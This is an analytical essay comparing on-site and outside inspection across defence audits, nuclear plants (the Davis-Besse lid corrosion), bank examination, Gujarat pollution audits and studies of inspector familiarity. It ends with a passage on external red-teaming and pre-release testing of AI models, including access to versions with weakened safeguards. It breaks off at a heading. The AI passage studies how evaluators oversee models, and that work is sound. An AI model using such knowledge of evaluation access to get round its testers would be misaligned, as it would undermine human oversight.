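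The pressure was clearly worse at the resident office, but the two offices' managers or workloads could explain the difference. With only one office of each type, more interviews could not show which explanation is right. The interviews also took place several years after most of the audits, and they did not test whether auditors become more lenient the longer they stay on site, which is the usual worry about inspectors at nuclear plants and banks.

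Staff described fewer cases of interference than the hotline complaints might suggest. Only 12 of the 68 said a supervisor had changed their results or ordered a change, and many of those interviewed said the usual reason was weak evidence or disagreement about how much a finding mattered. The DOD Inspector General accepted that such changes can be proper if supervisors document them. It agreed that the offices were a poor environment for good audits, but it could not judge GAO's charge that they were "abusive" because it found no consistent definition of the term.

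DCAA accepted 22 of the inspector general's 24 recommendations. It had already replaced 18 productivity measures with eight new ones, and auditors could now take unresolved disagreements with their managers to a deputy regional director. These changes address pressure on auditors and dropped findings without moving auditors off contractors' sites.

### Whether outside reviewers are enough

DCAA's own quality reviewers came from outside the offices they examined, and they often found the same faults as GAO. In reviews for fiscal 2007 and 2008, they found at least two seriously deficient audits at each of 19 offices, out of 40, but rated 18 of those 19 offices satisfactory.

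In May 2007, the Pentagon's inspector general similarly gave DCAA's quality controls a clean opinion for fiscal 2006, even though its report listed many serious deficiencies. DCAA later withdrew 39 audit reports from that year. Here too, the reviewers were independent enough to find the problems but did not let them affect the overall opinion.

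## Nuclear plants and banks: inspectors who stay for years

Nuclear power plants and large banks also have government inspectors who work on site full time. To keep them from growing lenient, regulators in both industries have tried to limit how long an inspector stays in one place.

A regulator can fail to stop a problem at several points. The inspector may not notice it, may not understand what it means, or may understand it but leave it out of the report. The agency may also get the report and do too little, though that does not count as a missed problem here. Moving inspectors off site could reduce one of these failures and increase another, since an inspector based elsewhere might report more frankly but notice less.

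### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, the programme began as a trial in 1974. The agency formally launched it in 1978 and had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022. The NRC generally assigns two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three inspectors to a site with three reactors.

Besides visiting the control room, resident inspectors watch tests and repairs of important equipment. They also check the plant's own records to see whether it fixed the faults it recorded. Plant workers can bring safety concerns to them. If something goes wrong, the inspectors give the NRC its first assessment.

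Residents cover the whole plant, so the NRC also sends specialists from its regional offices. It lists fire protection, radiation protection, security and emergency planning among their fields. Nuclear oversight therefore already combines resident and visiting inspectors.

A plant runs day and night, but resident inspectors mostly keep office hours. The NRC's manual sets a minimum of 50 hours a year per site for inspection late on weeknights, at weekends or on holidays. Those times make up about half the year, so the minimum covers little more than 1 percent of them. These inspections may still deter carelessness if the plant's staff can't predict when an inspector will turn up.

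To keep resident inspectors objective, the NRC limits their social contacts and the length of their postings, and has them inspect other sites. Postings used to be limited to five years. NRC staff wrote that this limit "appears to have contributed" to residents' objectivity, but they planned to try seven years to balance objectivity with experience (NRC, 1997). The limit is now seven years.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid

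In March 2002, FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, its nuclear plant in Ohio. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes how close the plant had come to an accident. Acid had eaten through the lid's six inches of carbon steel to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

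The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. The water had leaked through cracks in tubes that pass through the lid. An NRC team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although the plant had resident inspectors.

The resident inspectors could not have seen the hole on an ordinary walk around the plant because it was under insulation and about 900 pounds of boric acid. A thorough inspection of the lid required a shutdown. But they had access to several signs of a leak.

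| Sign | Earlier level | What changed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water lost through unidentified leaks | At most about 0.06 gallons a minute | Up to 0.8 in 1998, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | Below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon, so the NRC did not pursue it |
| Boric acid in the air coolers | Coolers seldom needed cleaning | 28 cleanings between late 1998 and May 2001 | FirstEnergy made cleaning part of routine maintenance |
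| Clogged filters on radiation monitors | New filters about once a month | Clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 | FirstEnergy tried to fix the problem but failed |
| Rust particles in the same filters | Not given | NRC inspectors noted them in 1999 | NRC reports called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel" |

A leaking valve had caused much of the extra water loss in 1998 and hidden the leak at the lid. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve, the loss was still at least two and a half times its old level. The NRC nevertheless called the repair effective in its inspection report.

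A resident should be better than a visitor at noticing such a change, because they know what is normal for that plant. But a resident can also get used to a fault that everyone at the plant treats as routine. GAO's simpler explanation was that the residents did not know that boric acid, rust and a small leak could together mean that the lid was corroding. Others at the NRC might have known, since the agency had been aware for about three decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts.

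The best chance to catch the corrosion came when the plant shut down to refuel in 2000. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the report but had no reason to doubt the official, and said he would not have thought the photographs important at the time. The other inspector said he might well have read the report and assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting, as planned. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had cleaned the lid, but it had not. NRC officials told GAO that inspectors don't have time to follow up every issue during refuelling.

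The NRC's written reports also stopped mentioning the signs. Several had mentioned them before the spring of 2000, when new rules limited reports to issues of more than minor significance. One resident inspector told the regional office about conditions at the plant, but the office neither sent more inspectors nor told him to look harder. Better reporting alone might not have helped. NRC officials said the agency would have acted only if its staff had considered the signs a significant safety concern.

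### How the hole came to light

FirstEnergy found the hole during an inspection that the NRC had requested because of cracks at another plant. In the spring of 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in several tubes in its reactor lids. The NRC and the industry then sorted the country's 69 reactors of this general type by whether they already had cracks and, if not, by how long and how hot they had run. Davis-Besse was among the 12 that caused the most concern. The NRC asked their operators to inspect the tubes by the end of 2001 or explain why they could safely wait.

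This comparison between plants led to the discovery, and someone who works at a single plant is badly placed to make it.

FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down sooner but then agreed to a shutdown in mid-February. GAO's consultants found that the agency had underestimated the risk of waiting, and even its own estimate was above the level it generally accepts. In 2004, the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted 2 to 13 months after the February shutdown. If the lower figure is right, the lid could have failed about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy first requested.

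NRC (2003) argued in a reply to its inspector general that FirstEnergy's information and the staff's own analysis had justified the short delay, and that the cracks were within the range its staff had predicted. This argument answers the criticism about the cracks but not the one about the hole.

### What the reviews blamed

According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. The agency trained inspectors to recognise boric acid damage and required plants to examine their lids more thoroughly. Bell (2004) recorded in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that a senior NRC official had called the agency's work during the 2000 refuelling an institutional failure.

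GAO gave three reasons why the inspections had failed. The residents did not know what the signs meant, they thought FirstEnergy had already explained and dealt with them, and the NRC did not assign enough inspectors to investigate. GAO did not list the residents becoming too friendly with the company as a reason. They did trust the company too much, but so did the agency as a whole, which rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" throughout the period.

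A separate team of visiting inspectors with the same training could have made the same mistake. A corrosion specialist would have had a better chance, whether based at the plant or visiting. The team that the NRC sent after the discovery had both kinds of knowledge, with a materials engineer, two senior reactor inspectors and one of Davis-Besse's residents. But the team already knew about the hole, so its success in explaining the corrosion doesn't show that visitors would have found it earlier.

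Resident inspectors can ask specialists at headquarters for technical help, but some have trouble working out whom to ask. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports a survey in which only 53 percent of resident inspectors felt they could easily work this out, and 20 percent felt they could not.

### Resident examiners at large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, also places staff inside the organisations they check. According to OCC's handbook, examiners work full time at the largest banks because those banks' activities are so varied and sometimes worldwide. In its annual report, OCC (2008) contrasted these resident teams with the examiners of small local banks, who worked from field offices.

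The financial crisis that began in 2007 led to several reviews of large banks' supervisors. In 2009, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, hired David Beim, a former Columbia Business School professor, to examine how it supervised banks. The New York Fed is part of the system that supervises banks' parent companies. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's 'intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports that Beim accused the institution of discouraging independent thinking. He said employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down", and he called the New York Fed "surprisingly bland in enforcing its rules against big banks".

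Beim's two complaints are about reporting the banks' problems and acting on them. Neither implies that examiners had failed to notice those problems. A manager who punishes dissent can also silence an examiner who works at the regulator's head office, just as managers overruled defence auditors who worked in a branch office away from the contractors. Beim's criticism is serious, but it is weak evidence that examiners should stop working inside the banks.

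### The peer review of 2013

The OCC asked senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by a former International Monetary Fund official, to review its work. They noted in their report (OCC, 2013) that the head examiner at each large bank moved on every five years, but that many junior examiners stayed at one bank for much longer.

They objected to this because examiners might become stale and too familiar with the bank's middle managers. Examiners might also have nothing to compare the bank with, and so "simply assume an institution's controls are adequate". An examiner could therefore be entirely independent and still miss a weakness, because he had never seen the job done better elsewhere. Working at the bank made this problem worse by separating examiners from colleagues at other banks.

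The reviewers recommended moving most resident examiners to shared OCC offices and rotating all examiners between banks. They also wanted more "horizontal" reviews, in which specialists examine the same risk at several banks. At one of the foreign agencies, specialists spent more than 30 percent of their review time at large banks on such comparisons.

This was expert opinion based on nine days of interviews and a reading of documents. The reviewers did not count problems that resident examiners had missed or compare resident examiners with those who worked elsewhere. The OCC had chosen supervisors from countries whose large banks had come through the crisis well, but those banks differed from American ones in many other ways.

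The reviewers also thought the OCC's examiners were good at spotting new risks early. But they found that the agency was sometimes slow to issue rules or guidance about those risks, partly because it wanted to coordinate with other regulators.

OCC staff also told the reviewers that some examiners were reluctant to lower a bank's rating from 2 to 3. American supervisors rate banks from 1 (best) to 5, and a drop from 2 to 3 can automatically restrict what a bank may do, which these examiners considered too harsh in some cases. Staff called a borderline bank a "dirty 2". The examiners had seen the problem but understated it, and an examiner based outside the bank would have the same reason to do so.

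### What the OCC changed

In its response, OCC (2014) agreed to gradually reduce the number of examiners at the banks but did not agree to move whole teams out. It planned to expand its group of lead experts and risk specialists from 21 to 100, partly by taking people from the resident teams. In cities with several large banks, examiners would move to a different bank every five years. Those who stayed on site would keep "unrestricted, real-time access" to the bank's information systems and could still talk to its managers in person.

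Two and a half years later, the OCC invited a team of five, three of whom had worked on the first review, to check on its progress. The team found that most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked at the banks (OCC, 2016). More of the large-bank staff now worked in OCC offices, but mainly because the agency had expanded its group of specialists. The new rotation policy excluded staff covered by the union agreement, and it let examiners change assignments within a bank's team but did little to move them between banks.

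The reviewers called the specialist group a success and believed that supervision had become more effective since 2013. If they were right, the OCC had improved supervision while most of its examiners still worked at the banks. The reviewers still wanted the examiners to move to OCC offices. To preserve access, they suggested secure data links from those offices and reserved rooms at the banks for visits. Their report is too old to show where the OCC's examiners work in 2026.

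It also suggests that finding problems was not the only difficulty. The number of unresolved formal warnings to large banks had risen steadily between 2005 and the first review. Examiners may have been finding more problems, or banks may have been taking longer to fix them. Either way, examiners had reported these problems, and the reviewers wanted the OCC to follow up on them better.

### Silicon Valley Bank

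Silicon Valley Bank, a fast-growing Californian bank that the Federal Reserve supervised, collapsed in March 2023 in what was then the second-biggest bank failure in American history. The following month, the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results of a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not done enough about those they identified.

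The supervisors therefore failed in two ways, but their failure to act is especially clear. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that the supervisors had noted clear cases of mismanagement months before the collapse. A second team that found the same faults would have added little unless someone had then made the bank correct them.

Barr also blamed policy from above. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, one of his four main conclusions was that a change in the stance of supervisory policy had lowered standards and impeded supervision. None of the four concerned where the supervisors worked, so the case isn't evidence for or against resident examiners, though it shows how much can go wrong after an examiner has found a problem. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own conduct, but its findings are fairly credible because they were unfavourable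 to itself.

### The case for keeping inspectors on site

The NRC says its resident inspectors have contributed directly to plant safety over 50 years. This is hard to test because every American nuclear plant has them, so there are no similar plants without them for comparison. The best evidence that on-site inspectors give early warning is the peer reviewers' praise for the OCC's examiners, although the reviewers did not say how much of the examiners' success came from working inside the banks.

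Davis-Besse offers evidence for both resident inspectors and outside reviewers. The residents learned of most of the signs while the corrosion was still growing, as an early warning system should allow. But the plant also recorded the leakage rate and the repeated cleanings, so a visitor who knew what to look for could have found them in the files.

Being stationed on site probably matters more for a nuclear inspector than for a bank examiner. A nuclear inspector has to be at the plant to watch a test or a repair, and may learn things from workers that nobody writes down. A bank examiner can read much of what they need in documents and databases over a secure link. Meeting managers in person is still useful, but an examiner can do some of that on visits.

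### What limits on tenure can and can't do

The NRC and the OCC's reviewers both believed that rotating inspectors keeps them objective, but neither offered a measurement of this effect. Better evidence on rotation comes from studies of company auditors.

Inspectors who rotate out also take their knowledge with them. Banks told the OCC's reviewers that changing the head examiner had value but could be disruptive, and the reviewers advised against replacing all the senior people at once. At a nuclear plant with two resident inspectors, their seven-year postings could be staggered so that each new arrival joined someone who had been there for three and a half years.

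Such limits might not have helped at Davis-Besse. The signs lasted from 1998 to early 2002, so one inspector could have stayed throughout under either a five-year or a seven-year limit. A newcomer might have asked why the coolers needed cleaning so often. But a newcomer who arrived in 2000 would not have seen the plant when the coolers seldom needed cleaning, and with the same training would probably not have connected the acid with the lid. Rotation between plants helps most if new inspectors know something their predecessors didn't, as someone from Oconee might have after the spring of 2001.

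### The NRC's cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now reducing its inspections. On March 25, 2026, its commissioners voted for a leaner system of oversight. *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut in routine inspection hours at 38 percent, including changes made in 2025 and changes to security inspections that the agency has only proposed. The agency cites better plant performance, better technology, a law and a presidential order as reasons.

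Officials said the proposed cuts would not affect on-site inspectors, according to the television station KEYT. If so, much of the reduction may have to come from the visiting specialists, unless resident inspectors keep their posts but do fewer formal inspections. Losing specialists would probably be risky, because the residents at Davis-Besse had seen the signs but needed someone who could interpret them.

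The NRC's review found clear evidence that plants have performed better since 2000, and they may well need less inspection than they did then. But the agency still has to be able to tell when a plant with a good record is getting worse. It inspected Davis-Besse less while acid was corroding the reactor's lid, because it considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer.

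## Studies that separate familiarity, payment and teamwork

An inspector who works on site differs from an outside one in several ways. She gets to know the staff, may share some of the testing with them, and in some industries is paid by the firm she inspects. When she misses a problem, that case alone rarely shows which of these differences was the cause.

Several groups of researchers have tried to study familiarity, payment and teamwork separately. Most of the inspectors they studied made short visits, so the results apply to resident inspectors only by analogy. But one of the studies was a randomised experiment, unlike the official reviews.

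### Payment: pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor spends about a day at the factory in each of three seasons, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

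Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They left about half of the plants under the old system and put the rest, chosen at random, under a new one for 2009 and 2010. 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, gives the number of plants under the new system as 233. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
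- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

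Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors' readings also put a suspiciously high 73 percent of plants just under the limit, compared with 19 percent in the engineers' readings.

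To measure the effect of the new system across all pollutants, let A be the share of auditors' readings that were within the limit and B the share of the engineers' readings that were. The gap A − B is then the rate of false reports of compliance:

effect = (A − B under the new system) − (A − B under the old system) = 5.4 − 28.8 = −23.4 percentage points

False reports therefore fell by about 80 percent. Subtracting B matters because plants under the new system might have become cleaner, which would change the auditors' readings even if their honesty stayed the same.

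Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system. So the new system did not get better reports merely by attracting more honest firms. Firms also probably did not improve only because they knew they were in a study, since that should have affected all their audits. The evidence is weaker when the comparison within firms also uses the back-checks, because a difference as large as the one found would arise by chance about one time in eight.

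Auditors in both groups arranged their visits with the plants in advance. False reports fell by four-fifths even though auditors worked in the same place as before. The old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. So a limit on tenure was already in force, at least on paper, when more than a quarter of readings were false reports of compliance.

The trial's main weakness is that it changed several things at once, so its results can't isolate the effect of central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can take the money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with back-checks.

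There are some clues about the effect of each part of the new system. Auditors reported more pollution under it from the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. At the start of the second year, their readings jumped by another quarter of a standard deviation, while readings under the old system stayed about level. The accuracy bonus is the obvious explanation, but all the auditors under the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. The back-checks probably had their own effect. Firms that had recently had a reading rechecked at an ordinary plant became more accurate at their other ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised those might be checked too.

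The engineers rechecked only a fifth of the Gujarat auditors' readings. But the auditors had a reason to be accurate every time because, unlike inspectors with an observer beside them, they did not know which readings would be rechecked.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of misses. Many of the false readings in Gujarat were probably made up, and better incentives can discourage auditors from doing that. They help much less when an honest inspector sees rust in a filter and doesn't know what it means. Auditors can also face pressure when the client doesn't pay them, as the defence auditors who dropped their findings worked for the government.

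The more honest audits reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report. But the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

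### Familiarity: inspectors who return

Researchers who study familiarity have to tell a less attentive inspector from an improved site.

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) compares what Florida restaurant inspectors reported on a second visit with what new inspectors reported after taking over. The new inspectors reported 13 to 18 percent more violations, after adjusting for differences in how strict inspectors were. If restaurants had simply been improving, the new inspectors should have found fewer.

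If all the extra violations were already there on the second visit, the earlier inspector left out about 12 to 15 percent of what the new one reported. Jin and Lee think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant. The comparison is limited because it relies on what inspectors chose to write down. Some of the extra violations may have been new, or the earlier inspector may have seen them and considered them too minor to report.

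Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a similar pattern among private auditors who check working conditions in factories that supply large brands. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers, all by one large auditing company. Audit teams reported fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, and when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. The payment finding fits the Gujarat result.

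Short and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of returning auditors. Auditors may become friendly with the managers and start to see things their way. They may also concentrate on the areas where they found problems last time and overlook others. Rules about social contact could limit the friendliness, but they wouldn't make an auditor check new areas. Sending a different auditor could address both problems.

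In the same study, teams with less auditing experience or less training reported fewer violations, which suggests that experience in the job is an advantage. A company that rotates its auditors between factories can keep that experience and lose only their knowledge of particular factories.

Short and colleagues, like Jin and Lee, counted reported violations and had no second team to check them. They also used existing records rather than a randomized experiment. A factory may have fixed its faults before an auditor returned, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose buyers pay.

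Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, avoided some of these problems by looking at whether products were later recalled. They studied FDA inspections of American medical device plants. If investigators find what is wrong at a plant, bad inspection results should be followed by more recalls than good ones. According to DOTmed (2017), the study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years.

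Inspection results predicted recalls well when the investigator was new to the plant. On return visits, they were "not nearly as predictive", Ball said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever result the investigator gave. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* puts the increase at 21 percent for the same investigator's second visit and 57 percent for the third.

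In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball argues that recalls are a more objective measure than violations because they are hard to manipulate. His colleague Siemsen suggests that a plant's managers may relax their standards once they know the investigator. If so, familiarity affects the plant as well as the inspector, and the plant has more problems that could be missed.

Recalls are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how readily a company admits that a product is faulty. If the FDA tended to send the same investigator back to plants with known problems, those plants would have more recalls even if familiarity did no harm. A statistical model can adjust for some differences between plants, but probably not for everything the agency knew.

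The larger of the two increases also comes from few visits. An appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 visits that were an investigator's first to a plant, 1,285 second visits and only 285 later ones. There were more first visits than plants, so on at least 950 of them the investigator was new to a plant that someone else had already inspected. Those visits make it easier to separate the investigator's familiarity with a plant from the plant's experience of being inspected.

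DOTmed reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent. The published increases suggest a smaller benefit. Second visits made up 27 percent of inspections and later ones 6 percent, so the average risk compared with a first visit is:

1 + 0.27 × 0.21 + 0.06 × 0.57 ≈ 1.09

If every visit were a first visit, recalls would fall by about 8 percent. This rough calculation assumes that each inspection covers the same length of time and that plants are otherwise alike. The benefit would be larger if repeat visits were concentrated at plants with many recalls, but 20 percent still looks optimistic.

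Familiarity may also make inspectors more lenient about problems they do report. In *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) found that government inspectors of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico imposed less severe sanctions on offenders they were more familiar with. Lighter sanctions give the operator less reason to fix a problem, even though the inspector did not miss it.

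Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that familiarity reduces what inspectors report, because their findings agree despite differences in industry, method and type of inspector. In Florida and at the device plants, the effect appeared by the second visit. If resident inspectors lose attention as quickly, the limits of five or seven years at banks and nuclear plants come far too late to prevent the loss. But residents also learn things about a plant that a restaurant inspector has no time to learn, and none of these studies measured how much that knowledge helps.

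### Teamwork: a second inspector on an oil platform

Ordinary inspection records can't easily show whether adding a second inspector uncovers more problems. Agencies tend to send larger teams where they expect trouble, so larger teams would find more violations even if the extra people did nothing.

The offshore study used the weather to avoid this problem. Inspectors fly to the platforms by helicopter, and an early version of the study, *The Impact of Inspector Group Size on Enforcement* (Cohen and Muehlenbachs), used flying conditions to predict how many inspectors went. The weather doesn't depend on how well a company runs its platform, so if inspections in conditions that bring larger teams also find more violations, the extra inspectors are the likely cause.

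Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen again used the weather to study team size in the published version, *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2016). Adding an inspector led to more detected violations and more severe sanctions for them. A colleague's presence may make it harder to let an operator off lightly, or two people may gather better evidence of how serious a problem is.

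The method works only if the weather affects inspections through team size alone. But bad flying conditions could also shorten a visit, for example, and inspectors in a hurry would find less.

These results support using larger teams of government inspectors. They don't show that outsiders should test alongside the firm's staff, because the extra person on the platform also worked for the regulator. An employee of the oil company might notice as many problems but have less reason to report them.

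These studies also do not show that two inspectors find more together than apart. Two inspectors who visit a platform together may miss more of the same problems than two who visit separately. A fair test would compare a joint visit by two inspectors with two solo visits by different inspectors.

The gender mix of a team may matter as well as its size. Short and colleagues found that all-male teams of factory auditors reported fewer violations than teams that included women. Mixed teams may notice more, or workers may tell them more, but the gap could also reflect differences between the factories each type of team audited.

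### Shared work: auditors and their clients' staff

Financial auditing has long had a form of joint review. Many companies employ internal auditors to check their accounts and controls. In "direct assistance", outside auditors use these employees to do part of the external audit. According to the accounting firm KPM, American standards require the outside auditors to direct, supervise and review the work.

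Internal auditors may go easy on their employer. In its guide *Can internal auditors be used to provide direct assistance*, ACCA, a professional body for accountants, tells outside auditors to assess threats to internal auditors' objectivity before using them. It adds that the guidelines on direct assistance do not apply to audits under British standards.

*Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* separates an internal auditor's competence to detect a misstatement from the independence she needs to insist on correcting it. An employee who helps the outside auditors may be very good at finding errors, since she knows the company's systems better than they do. But if she lacks independence, their supervision can only partly make up for it. They can review the tests she reports, but they may not know about a suspicious account she chose not to mention.

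The evidence that direct assistance saves time is stronger than the evidence that it affects what auditors miss. *Internal Audit Assistance and External Audit Timeliness* found that external audits finished sooner when internal auditors helped. A faster audit may be more efficient or less thorough, and finishing dates alone can't distinguish the two. The help may also weaken internal auditing, because internal auditors who spend weeks on the external audit have less time for their own checks.

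Counts of reported faults don't show how many were missed, either. In *The Role of the Internal Audit Function in the Disclosure of Material Weaknesses*, Lin, Pizzini and colleagues (2011) studied 214 firms and found that those with better-educated internal auditors disclosed fewer serious weaknesses in their financial controls. These firms may have had better controls to begin with, so the lower count doesn't imply that their auditors missed more.

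*Auditor Involvement in Clients' Financial Reporting and Audit Quality*, a more recent study, comes closer to measuring misses, although it looks at help in the opposite direction, from outside auditors who become involved in preparing their clients' financial reports. These auditors might learn more about the company and so detect more errors, but they would also end up auditing their own work. In American data from 1995 to 2022, the study found that closer involvement went with fewer enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. It also found some evidence that more involved auditors were more likely to issue a modified opinion, meaning one that differs from the standard clean opinion.

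This counts against the view that close collaboration always makes auditors miss more. If involvement had mainly made them deferential, we would expect them to have issued fewer modified opinions and the SEC to have had more misstatements to pursue. But the SEC can only bring an enforcement action over a misstatement it has detected, so the measure leaves out errors that both the auditor and the SEC missed. Companies that work closely with their auditors may also keep better accounts to begin with. The study doesn't test direct assistance, where the client's employees carry out some of the audit, so whether that makes auditors miss more remains uncertain.

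### What can change while the reviewer stays on site

Most of these influences are separate from the reviewer's location, and an overseer can change them without moving anyone off site.

| Influence | Always present in co-located review? | Remedy that keeps the reviewer on site |
|---|---|---|
| The audited party pays the reviewer | No | Pay a fixed fee from a central fund |
| The audited party chooses the reviewer | No | Assign reviewers at random |
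| The reviewer works with the audited party's staff | No, though joint review requires it | Let outsiders run some tests alone |
| The reviewer knows the site and its staff | To some degree, and more over time | Rotate reviewers |
| The audited party knows the reviewer is there | Almost always | Make some checks unannounced |

Payment is the easiest of the three to separate from location, because defence auditors already work at contractors' plants on the government's payroll. Randomly assigning reviewers is harder where few people have the right skills, because the same reviewers would keep returning to the same firms.

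Joint review requires teamwork, but it can limit how much the outsiders depend on their hosts. They could test part of the system alone and write down their findings before they see the staff's list. They could also repeat a random sample of the staff's tests, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. Either step would give an overseer some independent results to compare with the staff's.

Rotation reduces familiarity but can't remove it from a resident posting, because a reviewer who works at a site every day will get to know it within weeks.

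The audited party's knowledge that a reviewer is present is the hardest factor to remove. The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day of the visit, and the new system did not change this. A resident inspector can enter a control room unannounced at any hour, but everyone at the plant still knows that an inspector works there.

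## Joint testing and red-teaming of AI models

Outsiders can test an AI model remotely by sending it questions or tasks over the internet, but testing remotely doesn't make them independent of the company that developed it. The company decides whether they can test the model before its release or without its safeguards, and whether they can read the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The company may also decide what they can publish.

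AI testing is harder to classify as co-located or independent than nursing-home inspection, because where testers work doesn't determine who writes the tests. A tester with a desk at the company may design every test herself, and a tester in London may use questions that the company wrote.

### Forms of access

Some tests don't involve the model's developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own. It marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and 3 as done without the developer's involvement. Those three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. In such tests, the outsiders choose the scope, run everything and decide what to publish. But they can start only after the model is released, so their findings come too late to delay the release.

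Outsiders need the company's help to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside teams that apply their own methods to an early version of a model. OpenAI has given some of them versions with weaker safeguards, so they can see what the model could do if someone got past the normal ones. It has let others read the model's reasoning. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and their contracts require OpenAI's written approval before they publish. OpenAI offers to pay all of them and says payment never depends on the results. One tester, METR, refuses payment but accepts free use of the models.

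Testers often have little time for such tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Safety Institute before it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, set out three levels of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or up to two weeks with checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work would take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests, in which experts probe the model at length, could take several weeks. The institute itself chose which risks to test for and gave priority to those that could do the most harm.

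In a methodology review, the company runs the tests and outsiders judge how good the tests were. OpenAI arranged such a review for gpt-oss, a model it was about to let anyone download, when it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders have the equipment for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and shared its methods and results with the reviewers over several weeks. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, which makes it unusually easy to see what the outsiders added. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the AI developers' industry body, a methodology review can't catch errors that emerge only when the tests run.

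The closest thing to joint review is what the Forum calls "supplementation", in which outside specialists extend the company's team. For example, a virologist might write the questions for a biology test that the company then runs. The Forum says this depends on "smooth integration with internal teams".

A few outsiders have also worked with companies' internal systems or records. The table compares the main arrangements, using OpenAI's terms for publication.

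| Arrangement | Who chooses the scope | Who runs the tests | Access | Length | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test without the company | Tester | Tester | Public model | Up to the tester | Tester |
| Test before release | Company and tester | Tester | Early version, sometimes with weaker safeguards or readable reasoning | Days to several weeks | Company must approve |
| Methodology review | Company | Company | Methods and results | Several weeks | Company must approve |
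| Investigation of an incident on site | Company and investigators | Investigators | Records and staff | Six days | Company can redact |

### What the company tells testers beforehand

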